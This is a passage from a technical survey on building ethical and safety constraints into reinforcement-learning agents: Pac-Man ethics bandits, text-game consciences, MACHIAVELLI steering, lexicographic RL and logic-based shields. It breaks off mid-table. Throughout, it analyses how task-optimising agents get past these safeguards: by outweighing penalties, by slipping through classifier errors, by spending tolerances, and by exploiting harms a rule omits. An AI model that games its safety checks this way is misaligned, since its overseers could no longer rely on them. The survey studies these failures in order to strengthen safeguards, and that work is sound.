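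At moderate weights, the bandit learned to play the reward policy while no ghost was scared and the constrained policy while at least one was. This is sensible, because Pac-Man can break the rule only when a ghost is scared. The bandit could learn when to switch only because the designers had given it the distance to scared ghosts.

Dividing control this way could still waste moves, even when both policies work as designed. The reward policy learned to value capsules partly because it eats ghosts after taking one. In the combined system, it may make a detour to a capsule, only for the constrained policy to take over and leave the ghosts alone.

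### Why the behaviour flips

Noothigattu and colleagues tried a range of weights $\lambda$, training the bandit for 100 games at each and testing it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22.

They don't derive this threshold, but a rough calculation gets close to it. Looking only at immediate rewards, eating a ghost adds $(1-\lambda)\cdot 200$ and costs $\lambda \cdot 930$. The two are equal when

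$$\lambda = \frac{200}{200 + 930} \approx 0.177.$$

Eating a ghost gives a net gain only below this weight. The agent's behavior changes abruptly there because every ghost has the same reward and penalty. If these differed between ghosts, the number eaten would fall in steps as the weight rose.

The observed threshold is higher than 0.177, probably because of the value terms. At a weight of 0.2175, the immediate rewards already count against eating a ghost by about 46 points, so something else must be favouring the reward policy. As Pac-Man approaches a scared ghost, $V^R$ rises because the reward policy would go on to eat it. $V^C$ should not fall, because the constrained policy would turn away. Each value is calculated as if its own policy will control every later step, which is the problem of "selfish" estimates again. The approach therefore raises the expected reward with no expected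 penalty until Pac-Man eats the ghost.

The same calculation shows that a large enough task reward can override the rule. At $\lambda = 0.4$, comfortably above the threshold, eating a ghost would be worthwhile again if it were worth more than 620 points instead of 200, even with the constrained policy unchanged.

The threshold also depends on the units. Without the rescaling, the ghost penalty would have been 0.97 and the break-even weight 0.995, so a weight of 0.22 doesn't mean that ethics has 22 per cent of the influence.

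There is also little reason to trust the size of the learned penalty, 930. As a check, the team ran inverse reinforcement learning on games played by the reward policy, where they knew the true rewards. Rescaled in the same way, the learned rewards were about +122 for winning and −837 for losing, compared with true values of +500 and −500. The team points out that these weights lead to almost the same best policy as the true ones, which is good enough for training a policy. But the bandit weighs the learned penalty against game points, so its size matters.

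### Whether the constrained policy is ethical

The version of the paper published in 2019 has "ethical values" in its title. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that nothing in the design justifies calling the constrained policy moral, which they think the Pac-Man team implies but doesn't say. In their view, an agent's behaviour counts as moral only relative to a moral standard, and the natural way to supply one in reinforcement learning is a separate moral reward function. The Pac-Man design has no such function, and its learned rewards mix the penalty for eating ghosts with rewards for eating dots and winning, so they represent neither morality nor self-interest.

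Raising $\lambda$ strengthens the rule against eating ghosts, but it also changes the overall penalty for losing, because the learned penalty is 225 and the game's is 500. A designer therefore can't adjust the ethics without also changing how the system plays the rest of the game.

A separate moral function would fix this, but it wouldn't make the agent good. Knoks and Slavkovik credit an earlier design with having such a function, although in one state the function gives the highest reward for killing three people. They call that moral theory very odd. Their test can therefore check whether a design keeps ethics and task apart, but not whether the ethics is any good.

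### A fixed penalty in text adventures

In text adventures, players type what they want to do, so a rule of conduct has to cover far more kinds of behaviour than in Pac-Man. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test built from 25 games by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. Over six months, students read more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelled the morally relevant events. Each harmful act has a degree from 1 to 3, with lying at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the degrees of its harms to others in one run of a game.

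The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The baseline agent, CALM, uses a language model to propose actions and a learned task value $Q$ to choose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues added what they call an artificial conscience. This is a second language model, trained on a collection of everyday moral judgements, which receives the proposed action as a short sentence beginning with "I" and returns an immorality score $f$. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the system subtracts a fixed penalty from the action's value:

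$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau],$$

where $c$ is the situation and the last factor is 1 if the action is over the threshold and 0 otherwise. The team describes a penalty of 10 as large enough to effectively ban an action.

| Agent | Immorality per run | Percentage of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed actions | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64 |
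| CALM with perfect moral labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 |

The paper's text reports that the conscience reduced immorality by 64 per cent and lowered it in 23 of the 25 games. Its table shows a fall from 3.13 to 1.90, which is 39 per cent, and lower immorality in 22 games. The 64 per cent probably comes from dividing the drop by 1.90 instead of 3.13. A 39 per cent reduction with almost no loss of progress is still a good result for such a simple rule.

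The team also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after each immoral action, instead of subtracting 10 from the action's value before the choice. With perfect labels, immorality was 1.26 with the reward penalty and 0.13 with the action-value penalty. The two penalties differ in size as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't settle whether it is better to penalize the reward or the action's value. The team acknowledges that the reward penalty has the advantage of coming after the action, when the consequences are known.

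### Two ways past the penalty

An immoral action can get past this conscience if its task value is high enough. CALM picks actions at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their values. Take a choice between one harmful and one harmless action, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the harmful one's task value is higher. With the penalty in place, the odds of choosing the harmful action are $e^{\Delta - 10}$ to 1:

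| Task value gap $\Delta$ | Probability of the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 12% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 12 | 88% |

A penalty of 10 is therefore close to a ban only while the gap is well below 10. The weight needed to enforce a strict priority depends on the largest gap the task can produce, and nothing limits that gap here. A theft that opens up the rest of a game could be worth far more than 10 points.

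The other way a harmful action can get through is if the classifier misjudges it. If the action's immorality score is below the threshold, the system subtracts nothing, however large the penalty is set. Such mistakes were common. On actions taken from the games, the classifier scored a random immoral action higher than a random harmless one 72.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It also judges each action without the surrounding scene, so it treats "I open the valve" as harmless even if someone is standing in the pipe.

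Replacing the classifier with perfect labels cut immorality from 1.90 to 0.13, so about 93 per cent of the immorality that remained under the conscience came from the classifier's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the last 0.13 to situations that the agent couldn't avoid, so large value gaps seem to have contributed almost nothing.

They might matter more for a better player. The finding that a conscience barely reduces performance comes from agents that completed, on average, less than 4 per cent of a game, so they rarely got far enough for an immoral act to be worth much. The human experts, who finished the games and took few unnecessary immoral actions, still had an average immorality of 14.12. An agent that could finish a game would learn high values for many of the same actions, and some of those values could exceed the penalty.

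### Steering an agent after training

Later work has mostly used MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave a trained agent unchanged and steer it while it plays. They turn the agent's task values into probabilities and mix them with probabilities from a classifier that favours harmless actions:

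$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{task}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

They compared this with an agent trained from the start with an artificial conscience like the one in Jiminy Cricket. In the results for ten games, an agent that chooses at random has 100 violations by definition, and points are a percentage of the maximum:

| Agent | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 11.98 |
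| Trained for reward only | 162.05 | 29.67 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 106.0 | 19.2 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 100.1 | 15.6 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 1.0$ | 94.7 | 11.9 |
| Trained with a conscience | 105.70 | 27.65 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering aligns agents better than the training-time conscience does, but their figures for total violations don't support this very well. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the steered agent had about as many violations as the agent trained with a conscience but scored 19.2 points, compared with 27.65 for the trained agent. At $\alpha = 1.0$, the steered agent scored no better than random play. An agent trained with the penalty can look for other ways to earn points, whereas a steered agent still follows a plan that the classifier keeps interrupting.

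Steering does better against one chosen type of harm. Each steered agent targeted a single type, and the totals in the table are averages over these agents. At $\alpha = 1.0$, an agent steered away from killing scored 50 for killing, compared with 162 for the reward-only agent and 102 for the one trained with a conscience. Steering also needs no retraining, so an operator can change the target at any time.

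Because the formula mixes probabilities instead of values, the task policy's share never exceeds $1-\alpha$, however large its values are. But the classifier can't rule out an action. If the task policy is certain to kill and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the combined agent kills at least half the time, whatever the classifier's output. Over ten such choices, the chance of at least one killing is at least 99.9 per cent.

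The classifiers detected 89.6 per cent of harmful actions on average, but only 66.7 per cent of unfair ones. They also raised many false alarms. Judging by the reported scores, only about 11 per cent of the actions flagged as killing actually involved killing. The team accepts this because it considers a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for safety, but false alarms also push the agent away from harmless actions that earn points.

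Reducing one harm can increase another. The team found that killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because the games often offer lying as the alternative to violence. An agent steered away from killing may therefore deceive more, and a classifier that detects only killing would miss the added deception.

Reversing a sign makes the module favour the behaviour it was meant to discourage, as with Vanderelst and Winfield's robots. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent trained with a conscience towards deception, its deception score rose from 98 to 162 at $\alpha = 0.8$, compared with 142 for the agent trained only for reward.

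In all these designs, the designer fixes the weight in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead raises the penalty weight after each avoidable violation that its checker detects and lowers it after safe actions. In one MACHIAVELLI game, this cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, while the average reward stayed about the same, at 55.5 compared with 54.0.

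## Giving safety strict priority: lexicographic learning and robot arms

Strict priority prevents a valuable task from outweighing safety, which can happen in most weighted designs. Roboticists have controlled arms this way since the 1980s. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand still while swinging its elbow, so the controller can move the elbow for a second task without disturbing the first.

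### Using the leftover movement

Each task controls some quantity, such as the position of the hand. A matrix $J$, the Jacobian, converts the joint speeds $u$ into the speed of that quantity, $Ju$. The null space of $J$ is the set of joint movements that leave the quantity unchanged. Task-priority control computes the movement for the higher task and adds only the part of the lower task's movement that lies in this null space:

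$$u = J_1^{\#} v_1 + N_1 u_2, \qquad N_1 = I - J_1^{\#} J_1.$$

Here $v_1$ is the speed required for the higher task, and $u_2$ is the movement that would serve the lower task alone. The pseudoinverse $J_1^{\#}$ of $J_1$ gives the smallest movement that produces $v_1$. Multiplying $u_2$ by the null-space projection $N_1$ removes every component that would disturb the higher task.

Take a cart on a flat floor beside a wall. Its command has two numbers, the speed away from the wall and the speed along it. The higher task keeps the distance to the wall constant, so $J_1 = (1 \;\; 0)$, $v_1 = 0$ and

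$$N_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the lower task's command is $(-3, 4)$, with the first component towards the wall and the second along it, the cart moves at $(0, 4)$. If the command is $(-3, 0)$, the cart stands still. Making the lower task's command a thousand times larger would not bring the cart any closer to the wall.

The method is still in use. *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) applies it to a walking robot's torso, swinging foot and arms. But each task uses up some of the robot's degrees of freedom. Controlling a hand's position and orientation takes six of the seven in a seven-joint arm, which leaves one for everything else. Once the higher-priority tasks have used all the degrees of freedom, the remaining tasks contribute nothing to the command, as *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path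 Integral Approach* (2025) points out. A safety task near the bottom of a long list may therefore have no effect.

### When the tasks conflict

The formula above simply discards the blocked part of the lower command. Many controllers, including the humanoid's, instead recompute the lower task's movement to get as close as possible to its target $v_2$ using the movement that remains:

$$u = u_1 + (J_2 N_1)^{\#}(v_2 - J_2 u_1),$$

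where $u_1$ is the higher task's movement. This can go badly wrong when the two tasks almost conflict. Suppose the lower task requires the cart to travel at 1 metre per second in a direction 6 degrees off a straight line into the wall. The cart can only move along the wall, and only about a tenth of that movement counts towards the target direction, so the controller commands nearly 10 metres per second. At 1 degree, it commands 57. The distance to the wall stays perfect throughout, but anyone standing beside the wall is in danger.

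Roboticists call this an algorithmic singularity. According to *A reverse priority approach to multi-task control of redundant robots*, existing methods either damp the calculation, which limits the speeds, or relax the lower-priority tasks. *Closed Loop Inverse Kinematics for Redundant Robots* describes a different failure, in which the secondary task's joint movement cancels the primary task's and the robot gets stuck. An exact projection prevents this by keeping the two movements at right angles, but damping can make the projection inexact.

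Fixing a quantity is also a clumsy way to express most safety rules. The cart's higher task blocks the command $(3, 4)$ as well, although moving away from the wall is safe. Escande, Mansard and Wieber, in *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, therefore solve for a strict hierarchy that can include inequalities, such as "do not move towards the wall". The method works down the list of tasks:

1. It starts with the set $S_0$ of commands that respect the hard limits.
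2. At level $k$, it looks in the remaining set $S_{k-1}$ for a command that satisfies the task. If none does, it relaxes the task by the smallest possible amount $\delta_k$, called the slack.
3. It keeps only the commands that do equally well on that task, and passes this smaller set $S_k$ to the next level.

For a task of the form $C_k u \ge d_k$, step 2 is

$$\min_{u \in S_{k-1},\, \delta_k} \delta_k^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k u \ge d_k - \delta_k.$$

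Because each set lies inside the one before, a lower task can never worsen the result of a higher one.

### A safety limit in second place

The hierarchy protects whatever the designer puts at the top, which need not be safety. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a seven-joint Franka arm that a person moves by a handle, as in rehabilitation. Collision avoidance and the limits on joints and torques were hard constraints. The feel of the handle came next, then a limit on the arm's kinetic energy, and then its posture. The energy limit protects the person, since a faster arm hits harder, but the controller relaxes it when it conflicts with the feel of the handle.

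In one test, a virtual force of up to 25 newtons pushed the arm back and forth. With the handle task ranked first, the arm kept closer to its intended feel but exceeded the energy limit. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two tasks, the arm stayed within the limit, but the forces at the handle changed. An ordinary single-layer controller also stayed within the limit and distorted the handle forces.

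Luo and colleagues justify the softer limit by noting that a safe energy level depends on the person and the contact, so nobody knows it exactly. This uncertainty is a fair reason to allow some slack, but it doesn't obviously justify ranking the limit below performance. The method also has no solution when no command satisfies all the hard constraints, because $S_0$ is then empty. They suggest guiding the person away from such situations, for example through a virtual-reality headset.

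### Learning with a priority order

A robot arm's controller ranks the commands available at one instant, but a learning agent also has to rank their long-term consequences. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) starts with the example of a hungry ass standing between two plates of food. If the ass goes to one plate, someone may steal the other, so it never moves and starves. The paper's compromise is to consider only policies that provide enough food to stay alive, and to choose the one that loses the fewest plates.

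To express "enough", they cap the value of food at a critical level. Without the cap, a policy that yields slightly more food would always rank higher, and the plates would never affect the choice. Gabor and colleagues note that a lower criterion is useful only if the main criterion has several best solutions.

Skalse and colleagues create these ties with a tolerance $\tau$ instead of a cap. They apply the corridor robot's allowance rule to learned values. The agent considers only actions whose safety value $Q_1$ is within $\tau$ of the best available, then picks the one with the highest task value $Q_2$.

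Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to the lexicographically best policy if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions. The argument starts with $Q_1$, which the agent learns as in ordinary Q-learning, improving its estimates of action values from experience. Once $Q_1$ has settled, the set of permitted actions stops changing, and learning $Q_2$ becomes an ordinary problem with fewer actions. The result covers the final policy, but *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee safety while the agent is learning.

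Gabor and colleagues tested their version on noughts and crosses, with winning or drawing as the first criterion and finishing quickly as the second. Against opponents that played partly or wholly at random, their learner avoided defeat in 96 to 100 per cent of the final positions it could reach, compared with 74 to 76 per cent for a learner with only the first criterion. The priority order itself probably contributed little to this difference. The second criterion made untried moves look attractive, so the learner explored more, and the single-criterion learner did about as well when the team gave it a standard exploration method.

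### With no allowance, noise decides

Learned estimates almost never tie exactly. Suppose two actions are equally safe, but the agent estimates their risks as 0.0200 and 0.0201. Under strict priority with $\tau = 0$, it takes the first, even if the second is worth 10 more task points. Estimation error then determines the action, and the task has no influence.

A tolerance helps only if the estimates are accurate enough. If each estimate can be wrong by up to $e$, two equally safe actions can appear $2e$ apart, so $\tau$ must be at least $2e$. If the smallest real difference in safety is $g$, two actions that differ can appear only $g - 2e$ apart, so $\tau$ must be less than that. Both conditions can hold only if $e < g/4$. If $g$ is 0.001, the agent would have to estimate every risk to within 0.00025. Ordinary Q-learning eventually reaches such accuracy in a small problem with finitely many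 states, but a neural network may never reach it.

### With an allowance, the task uses it

A larger tolerance permits more actions, but if faster actions are also riskier, the best permitted action for the task will usually be close to the limit. Like the corridor robot's risks, the losses add up over many decisions. Skalse and colleagues bound the total loss in the first objective by $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a tolerance of 0.05 per decision allows a loss of up to 5 in the long-run value.

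Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, provide some evidence of this spending. Their method learns from recorded data in two phases. It first trains a policy to minimise a safety cost, then fine-tunes the same policy for reward, with a penalty that rises whenever the cost exceeds a set limit. On five simulated tasks with speed limits, they compared it with an earlier method, LSPC-O, and with several others. The table gives costs as a fraction of the limit:

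| | LexiSafe reward | LexiSafe cost | LSPC-O reward | LSPC-O cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Average of five tasks | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

LexiSafe stayed within the limit on every task. Yang and colleagues treat any cost below 1 as equally safe, so by their standard its extra 0.02 reward makes it slightly better. But its safety cost was more than four times as high, which is a poor trade-off if a lower cost means fewer accidents. The costs are also averages over 250 runs, so with an average of 0.92, many individual runs probably exceeded the limit.

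### Good choices in each state, a bad route overall

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample that involves no noise. In a small maze, the direct route to the goal takes two steps but crosses a bad tile, while a four-step detour avoids it. The first priority is to reach the goal, and the second is to avoid bad tiles, so the detour is the best policy.

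Suppose the goal is worth 100 and $\gamma = 0.9$. At the start, the direct route has a goal value of 90 and the detour 72.9, so the agent will consider the detour only if its tolerance is at least 17.1. Once the agent is next to the goal, entering it is worth 100, while bumping into the outer wall and entering one step later is worth 90. Neither action touches a bad tile, so with a tolerance of 10 or more the agent may bump into the wall, and do so again at every later step. No single tolerance works, because the agent needs at least 17.1 to take the detour and less than 10 to be sure of finishing it.

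In general, both conditions can hold only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, but designers usually set it close to 1. As with "selfish" estimates, the cause is that each value is calculated as if the agent will head straight for the goal from the next step onwards, when it may delay again at that step. The cap that Gabor and colleagues proposed fails differently here. Only the final step into the goal reaches the full value, so everywhere else the agent maximises its goal value and takes the route over the bad tile.

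In the maze, the goal outranks safety. For the opposite order, Tercan and Prabhu cite Vamplew and colleagues (2011), who found that thresholded Q-learning fails when the first objective accumulates along the way, because it doesn't account for what the agent has already received. Harm usually accumulates this way. Suppose a robot may do at most 5 units of damage per trip and has already done 4. A fast route would do 3 more. The threshold permits this route because 3 is less than 5, and the trip ends with 7 units of damage. Adding the damage so far to the state would solve the problem, but the agent would have many more states to learn about.

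Tercan and Prabhu's remedy compares whole policies instead of choosing separately in each state. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters until the policy satisfies the first objective, then improves the second using only adjustments that should not worsen the first, much as null-space projection restricts joint movements. In a maze test, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time when avoiding bad tiles was ranked first, compared with 4 of 10 when reaching the goal was ranked first.

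### When priority equals a large weight

Under some conditions, a weighted sum gives the same choices as strict priority. Let the score of an action be $Q(a) - P\,h(a)$, where $h$ is its harm and $P$ the penalty per unit of harm. Suppose that task values differ by at most $R$, and that any two different levels of harm differ by at least $d$. Choosing the safer of two actions then saves at least $Pd$ in penalties and loses at most $R$ in task value. The safer action always wins if

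$$P > \frac{R}{d}.$$

| Situation | Task range $R$ | Smallest harm difference $d$ | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor robot | 10 | 0.02 | 500 |
| Finer differences in harm | 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| Task reward of up to 10 at every step, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| Harms can be arbitrarily close | 10 | 0 | No finite penalty is enough |

This is a worst-case figure. In the corridor, a penalty above 350 is enough to make the robot stop, because the slow pass it gives up is worth 7 points, not the full 10. The formula also explains why the text-game agents' fixed penalty of 10 and the Pac-Man agent's weight can fail. A large enough reward raises $R$ beyond what either can offset.

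A designer can control $R$ by compressing task values into a fixed range. If every value lies between 0 and 1, a penalty above 1,000 is enough to make a harm difference of 0.001 outweigh any difference in task value, however valuable the delivery is. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* uses a compressing function to give permission precedence over an agent's own value, and notes that forbidden actions only have to score below the best permitted one.

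A safety threshold can select a policy that no weighted sum of task and safety scores would select. Suppose three policies have task and safety scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the two weights add up to 1, the second policy always scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so no weighting selects the second. A rule that requires a safety score of at least 4 and then maximises the task score does select it.

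The equivalence also requires exact values. With a penalty of 10,000, an error of 0.001 in the estimated harm changes an action's score by 10 points, as much as the whole task range. The choice between equally safe actions therefore depends on noise, as it does under strict priority.

In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues trained one agent on its reward minus weighted costs for speeding and crashing, and raised the crash weight from 10 to 5,000. No setting gave a satisfactory policy, and higher weights did not reliably reduce crash violations. LexiSafe's phased training met the limits on both costs. But its last phase also subtracts a weighted cost, with a weight that changes during training, so the experiment is stronger evidence against fixed weights than against weighting in general.

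## Shields computed from a model of the environment

Under a strict priority order, an error in a learned estimate of harm can change which actions an agent permits. A shield in the strict sense uses no learned estimates, because a program computes it before training starts from a written safety rule and a model of what the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to do this for reinforcement learning, and one of their examples, a hot-water tank, is small enough to work through by hand.

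### Turning a rule into a game

The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The learner controls the valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way the learner has to discover. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch.

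The designer writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", here one second later. The requirement on closing the valve is

$$G\bigl((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\bigr).$$

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The full rule adds a matching requirement for opening, along with $G(\text{level} > 0)$ and $G(\text{level} < 100)$. The method handles only rules whose violation shows up after a finite time, such as "the tank never overflows." It can't handle "the drone eventually arrives," because no delay, however long, proves that the drone will never arrive.

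A program translates the rule into an automaton, a diagram whose states record whatever the rule depends on. The six states here record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds or long enough to switch. The designer also supplies an abstract model of the tank, which lists the water levels that can follow each level when the valve is open and when it is closed. The model has 100 levels and no probabilities, and it leaves out the heating.

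The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. One player sets the valve, and the other, the environment, picks the next water level. The game has 602 states: 600 combinations of six valve states and 100 water levels, one state for failure, and one for behaviour that the model rules out. To solve the game, the program works backwards from failure. It marks every state in which the environment can force a failure whatever the valve does, then every state in which the environment can force the game into a marked state, and so on until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the winning states.

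Near the top of the tank, the worst case is an inflow of 2 litres per second while nobody draws water:

| Valve | Highest winning level |
|---|---|
| Open, free to close | 99 litres |
| Open, must stay open 1 more second | 97 litres |
| Open, must stay open 2 more seconds | 95 litres |
| Closed, about to open | 93 litres |

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of full inflow would bring the tank to 100. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, since the tank can lose a litre per second while the valve has to stay closed.

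### Why a better task policy cannot break the guarantee

From every winning state, at least one action leads to a winning state, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield executes only such actions. A system that starts in a winning state therefore stays in winning states and never reaches failure.

The task policy's only role in this proof is to propose actions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) states the general result that any policy under such a shield is safe in the model. The shield prevents a policy from opening the valve at 94 litres, however far ahead the policy plans and however much reward it expects for doing so. The guarantee also holds during training, when a learner may be choosing actions at random.

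Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could cause a violation no matter what the learner did afterwards.

### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can use the same set of winning states, $W$, whether it is placed before or after the learner. A listing shield, placed before, gives the learner every action that leads into $W$. A correcting shield, placed after, replaces any action that doesn't lead into $W$ with a fixed substitute that does.

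A correcting shield is easy to add, even to a finished policy that has no information about the shield. A shield that supplies a list of allowed actions needs a learning algorithm that can accept the list, although several common algorithms now have versions that can, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM.

When the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward the learner gets for the action it proposed. The designer can punish the proposal, but the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. The designer can instead give the proposal the reward that the substitute earned. Unsafe proposals can then be part of the best policy, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

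The fixed substitute may also be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only a learner that ranked three actions and was not punished for rejected ones found the best route. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* reports experiments in which agents that chose from a list of safe actions outperformed agents whose actions the shield corrected.

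### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues compared learners with and without a correcting shield:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions of a 9×9 grid | Under 2 seconds | No negative rewards, and faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | No crashes, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | Under 1 second | Best policy reached much sooner |
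| Pac-Man-like maze, 18×5 | Under 7 seconds | Maze cleared from the first episode |

The learners improved faster partly because they didn't spend their early episodes crashing. The environments were small, though, and in the grid the model was exact. The experiments are good evidence about learning with a correct shield, but they don't test what happens when the model is wrong.

The review found a similar benefit in its own demonstration, where a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone. The model represented the second drone as an opponent trying to collide. With the shield, the learner never collided and needed a fraction of the training required without it. The review also warns that a restrictive shield can slow learning by keeping the agent away from experiences that would help it understand the task.

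The work of computing a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables. Designers can often leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. According to the review, this lets current methods handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

### What the model leaves out

In the tank game, the valve's side wins if the environment makes a move that the model rules out. Without this convention, no shield could exist, because the environment could add water even with the valve closed. The guarantee therefore holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If a fault raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102 without contradicting the proof.

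A task policy can make such a fault more dangerous even if it has no representation of the shield. If heating were cheapest with a nearly full tank, a good policy would keep the level close to the limit, where a small error in the model causes an overflow. A poor policy that let the level vary would bring it near the limit less often.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues prove that, for a rule that only forbids bad states, the model must include every transition that can really happen but needs no probabilities. It may also include impossible transitions, though each one can make the shield forbid actions that would have been safe. For example, a designer who is unsure about the inflow can allow for 3 litres per second, but the shield then forbids opening the valve above 90 litres.

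### Seeing only part of the state

The tank's shield needs the water level, but a robot often can't observe everything that matters, such as the position of another robot behind a wall. Carr and colleagues' method tracks every state the agent could be in, given its actions and observations so far. It permits an action only if the agent will still be able to avoid failure afterwards, whatever it observes next and whichever possible state is the true one.

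Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each of six grid tasks. Some agents kept the shield throughout, and others lost it after the first 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or gradually. The table gives the average number of violations per task:

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
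| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agents committed a violation in 63 per cent of their training episodes, where each episode could have at most one. Agents given the set of possible states but no shield were still unsafe. Suddenly switching off the shield went badly because the agents trained with it had not yet learned to avoid the actions it had been blocking.

Uncertainty restricts the agent, since the shield may forbid an action that is dangerous in any of the possible states. In a task with a pursuing robot, the shield at one point blocked moves south and east, and the agent used a turn to scan and narrow down the pursuer's position. The method also needs a correct model of the sensors. If a camera fails to detect a person and the model doesn't allow for that, the set of possible states no longer includes the true one, and the shield may permit driving into the person.

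### A harm the rule does not name

A longer version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues includes an agent that plays Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers, avoids or destroys objects, and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The safety rule required the submarine to surface in time and prohibited it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded agent never broke the rule and performed as well as an unshielded one.

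Neither part includes the objects that the player has to avoid. If a diver is just beyond one of these objects, the task policy can steer straight into the object. The shield will permit this as long as there is enough oxygen, because its only inputs are the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers. Improving the model or the game-solving would not change this.

A rule can also be too loose to prevent the harm it is meant to address. The tank's three-second requirement is meant to limit wear on the valve, but it allows a switch every three seconds, or 28,800 a day. In the simulated tank, energy use has low points at several water levels, so a policy may save energy by holding the level close to one of them. Holding it closer requires more frequent switching. A task policy that saves more energy could therefore wear out the valve sooner while obeying the rule at every step.

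### When no action is safe

Brorholt and colleagues describe a line of cars in which each car must keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the one in front. No shield exists for a car in the middle, because the car behind might hit and disable it, leaving it unable to control its distance to the car ahead. They therefore compute the shields in order, starting from the back. Each car's shield may assume that the car behind will not hit it, because that car's own shield guarantees this. The method also cut the computing time from hours to seconds. But the assumption about the car behind fails if a car without a shield joins the line.

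Random events cause the same difficulty more often. A shield built from a game must guard against every possible event, however unlikely. In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) found that such shields never produced a safe action for a simulated Earth-imaging satellite, so the researchers allowed a small risk.

The satellite could charge its battery, slow its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn it) or take images in one of two modes. The rule was to keep the battery above 20 per cent and the wheels below 80 per cent of their maximum speed. Reed and colleagues built a model with 100 states by running a physics simulator 10,000 times for each state and action, and computed three shields from it:

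- The one-step shield allows an action if the chance of breaking the rule at the next step is below 5 per cent.
- The two-step shield also counts a state as unsafe if it offers no safe action.
- The long-horizon shield computes the lowest achievable risk over many steps after each action, and requires that to be below 5 per cent.

They tested two policies, one rewarded only for the imaging task and one whose reward also covered the safety rule. Each policy flew 1,000 simulated missions of 90 actions. The table gives percentages of missions:

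| Shield | Task-only policy: task done | Task-only policy: rule broken | Safety-trained policy: task done | Safety-trained policy: rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
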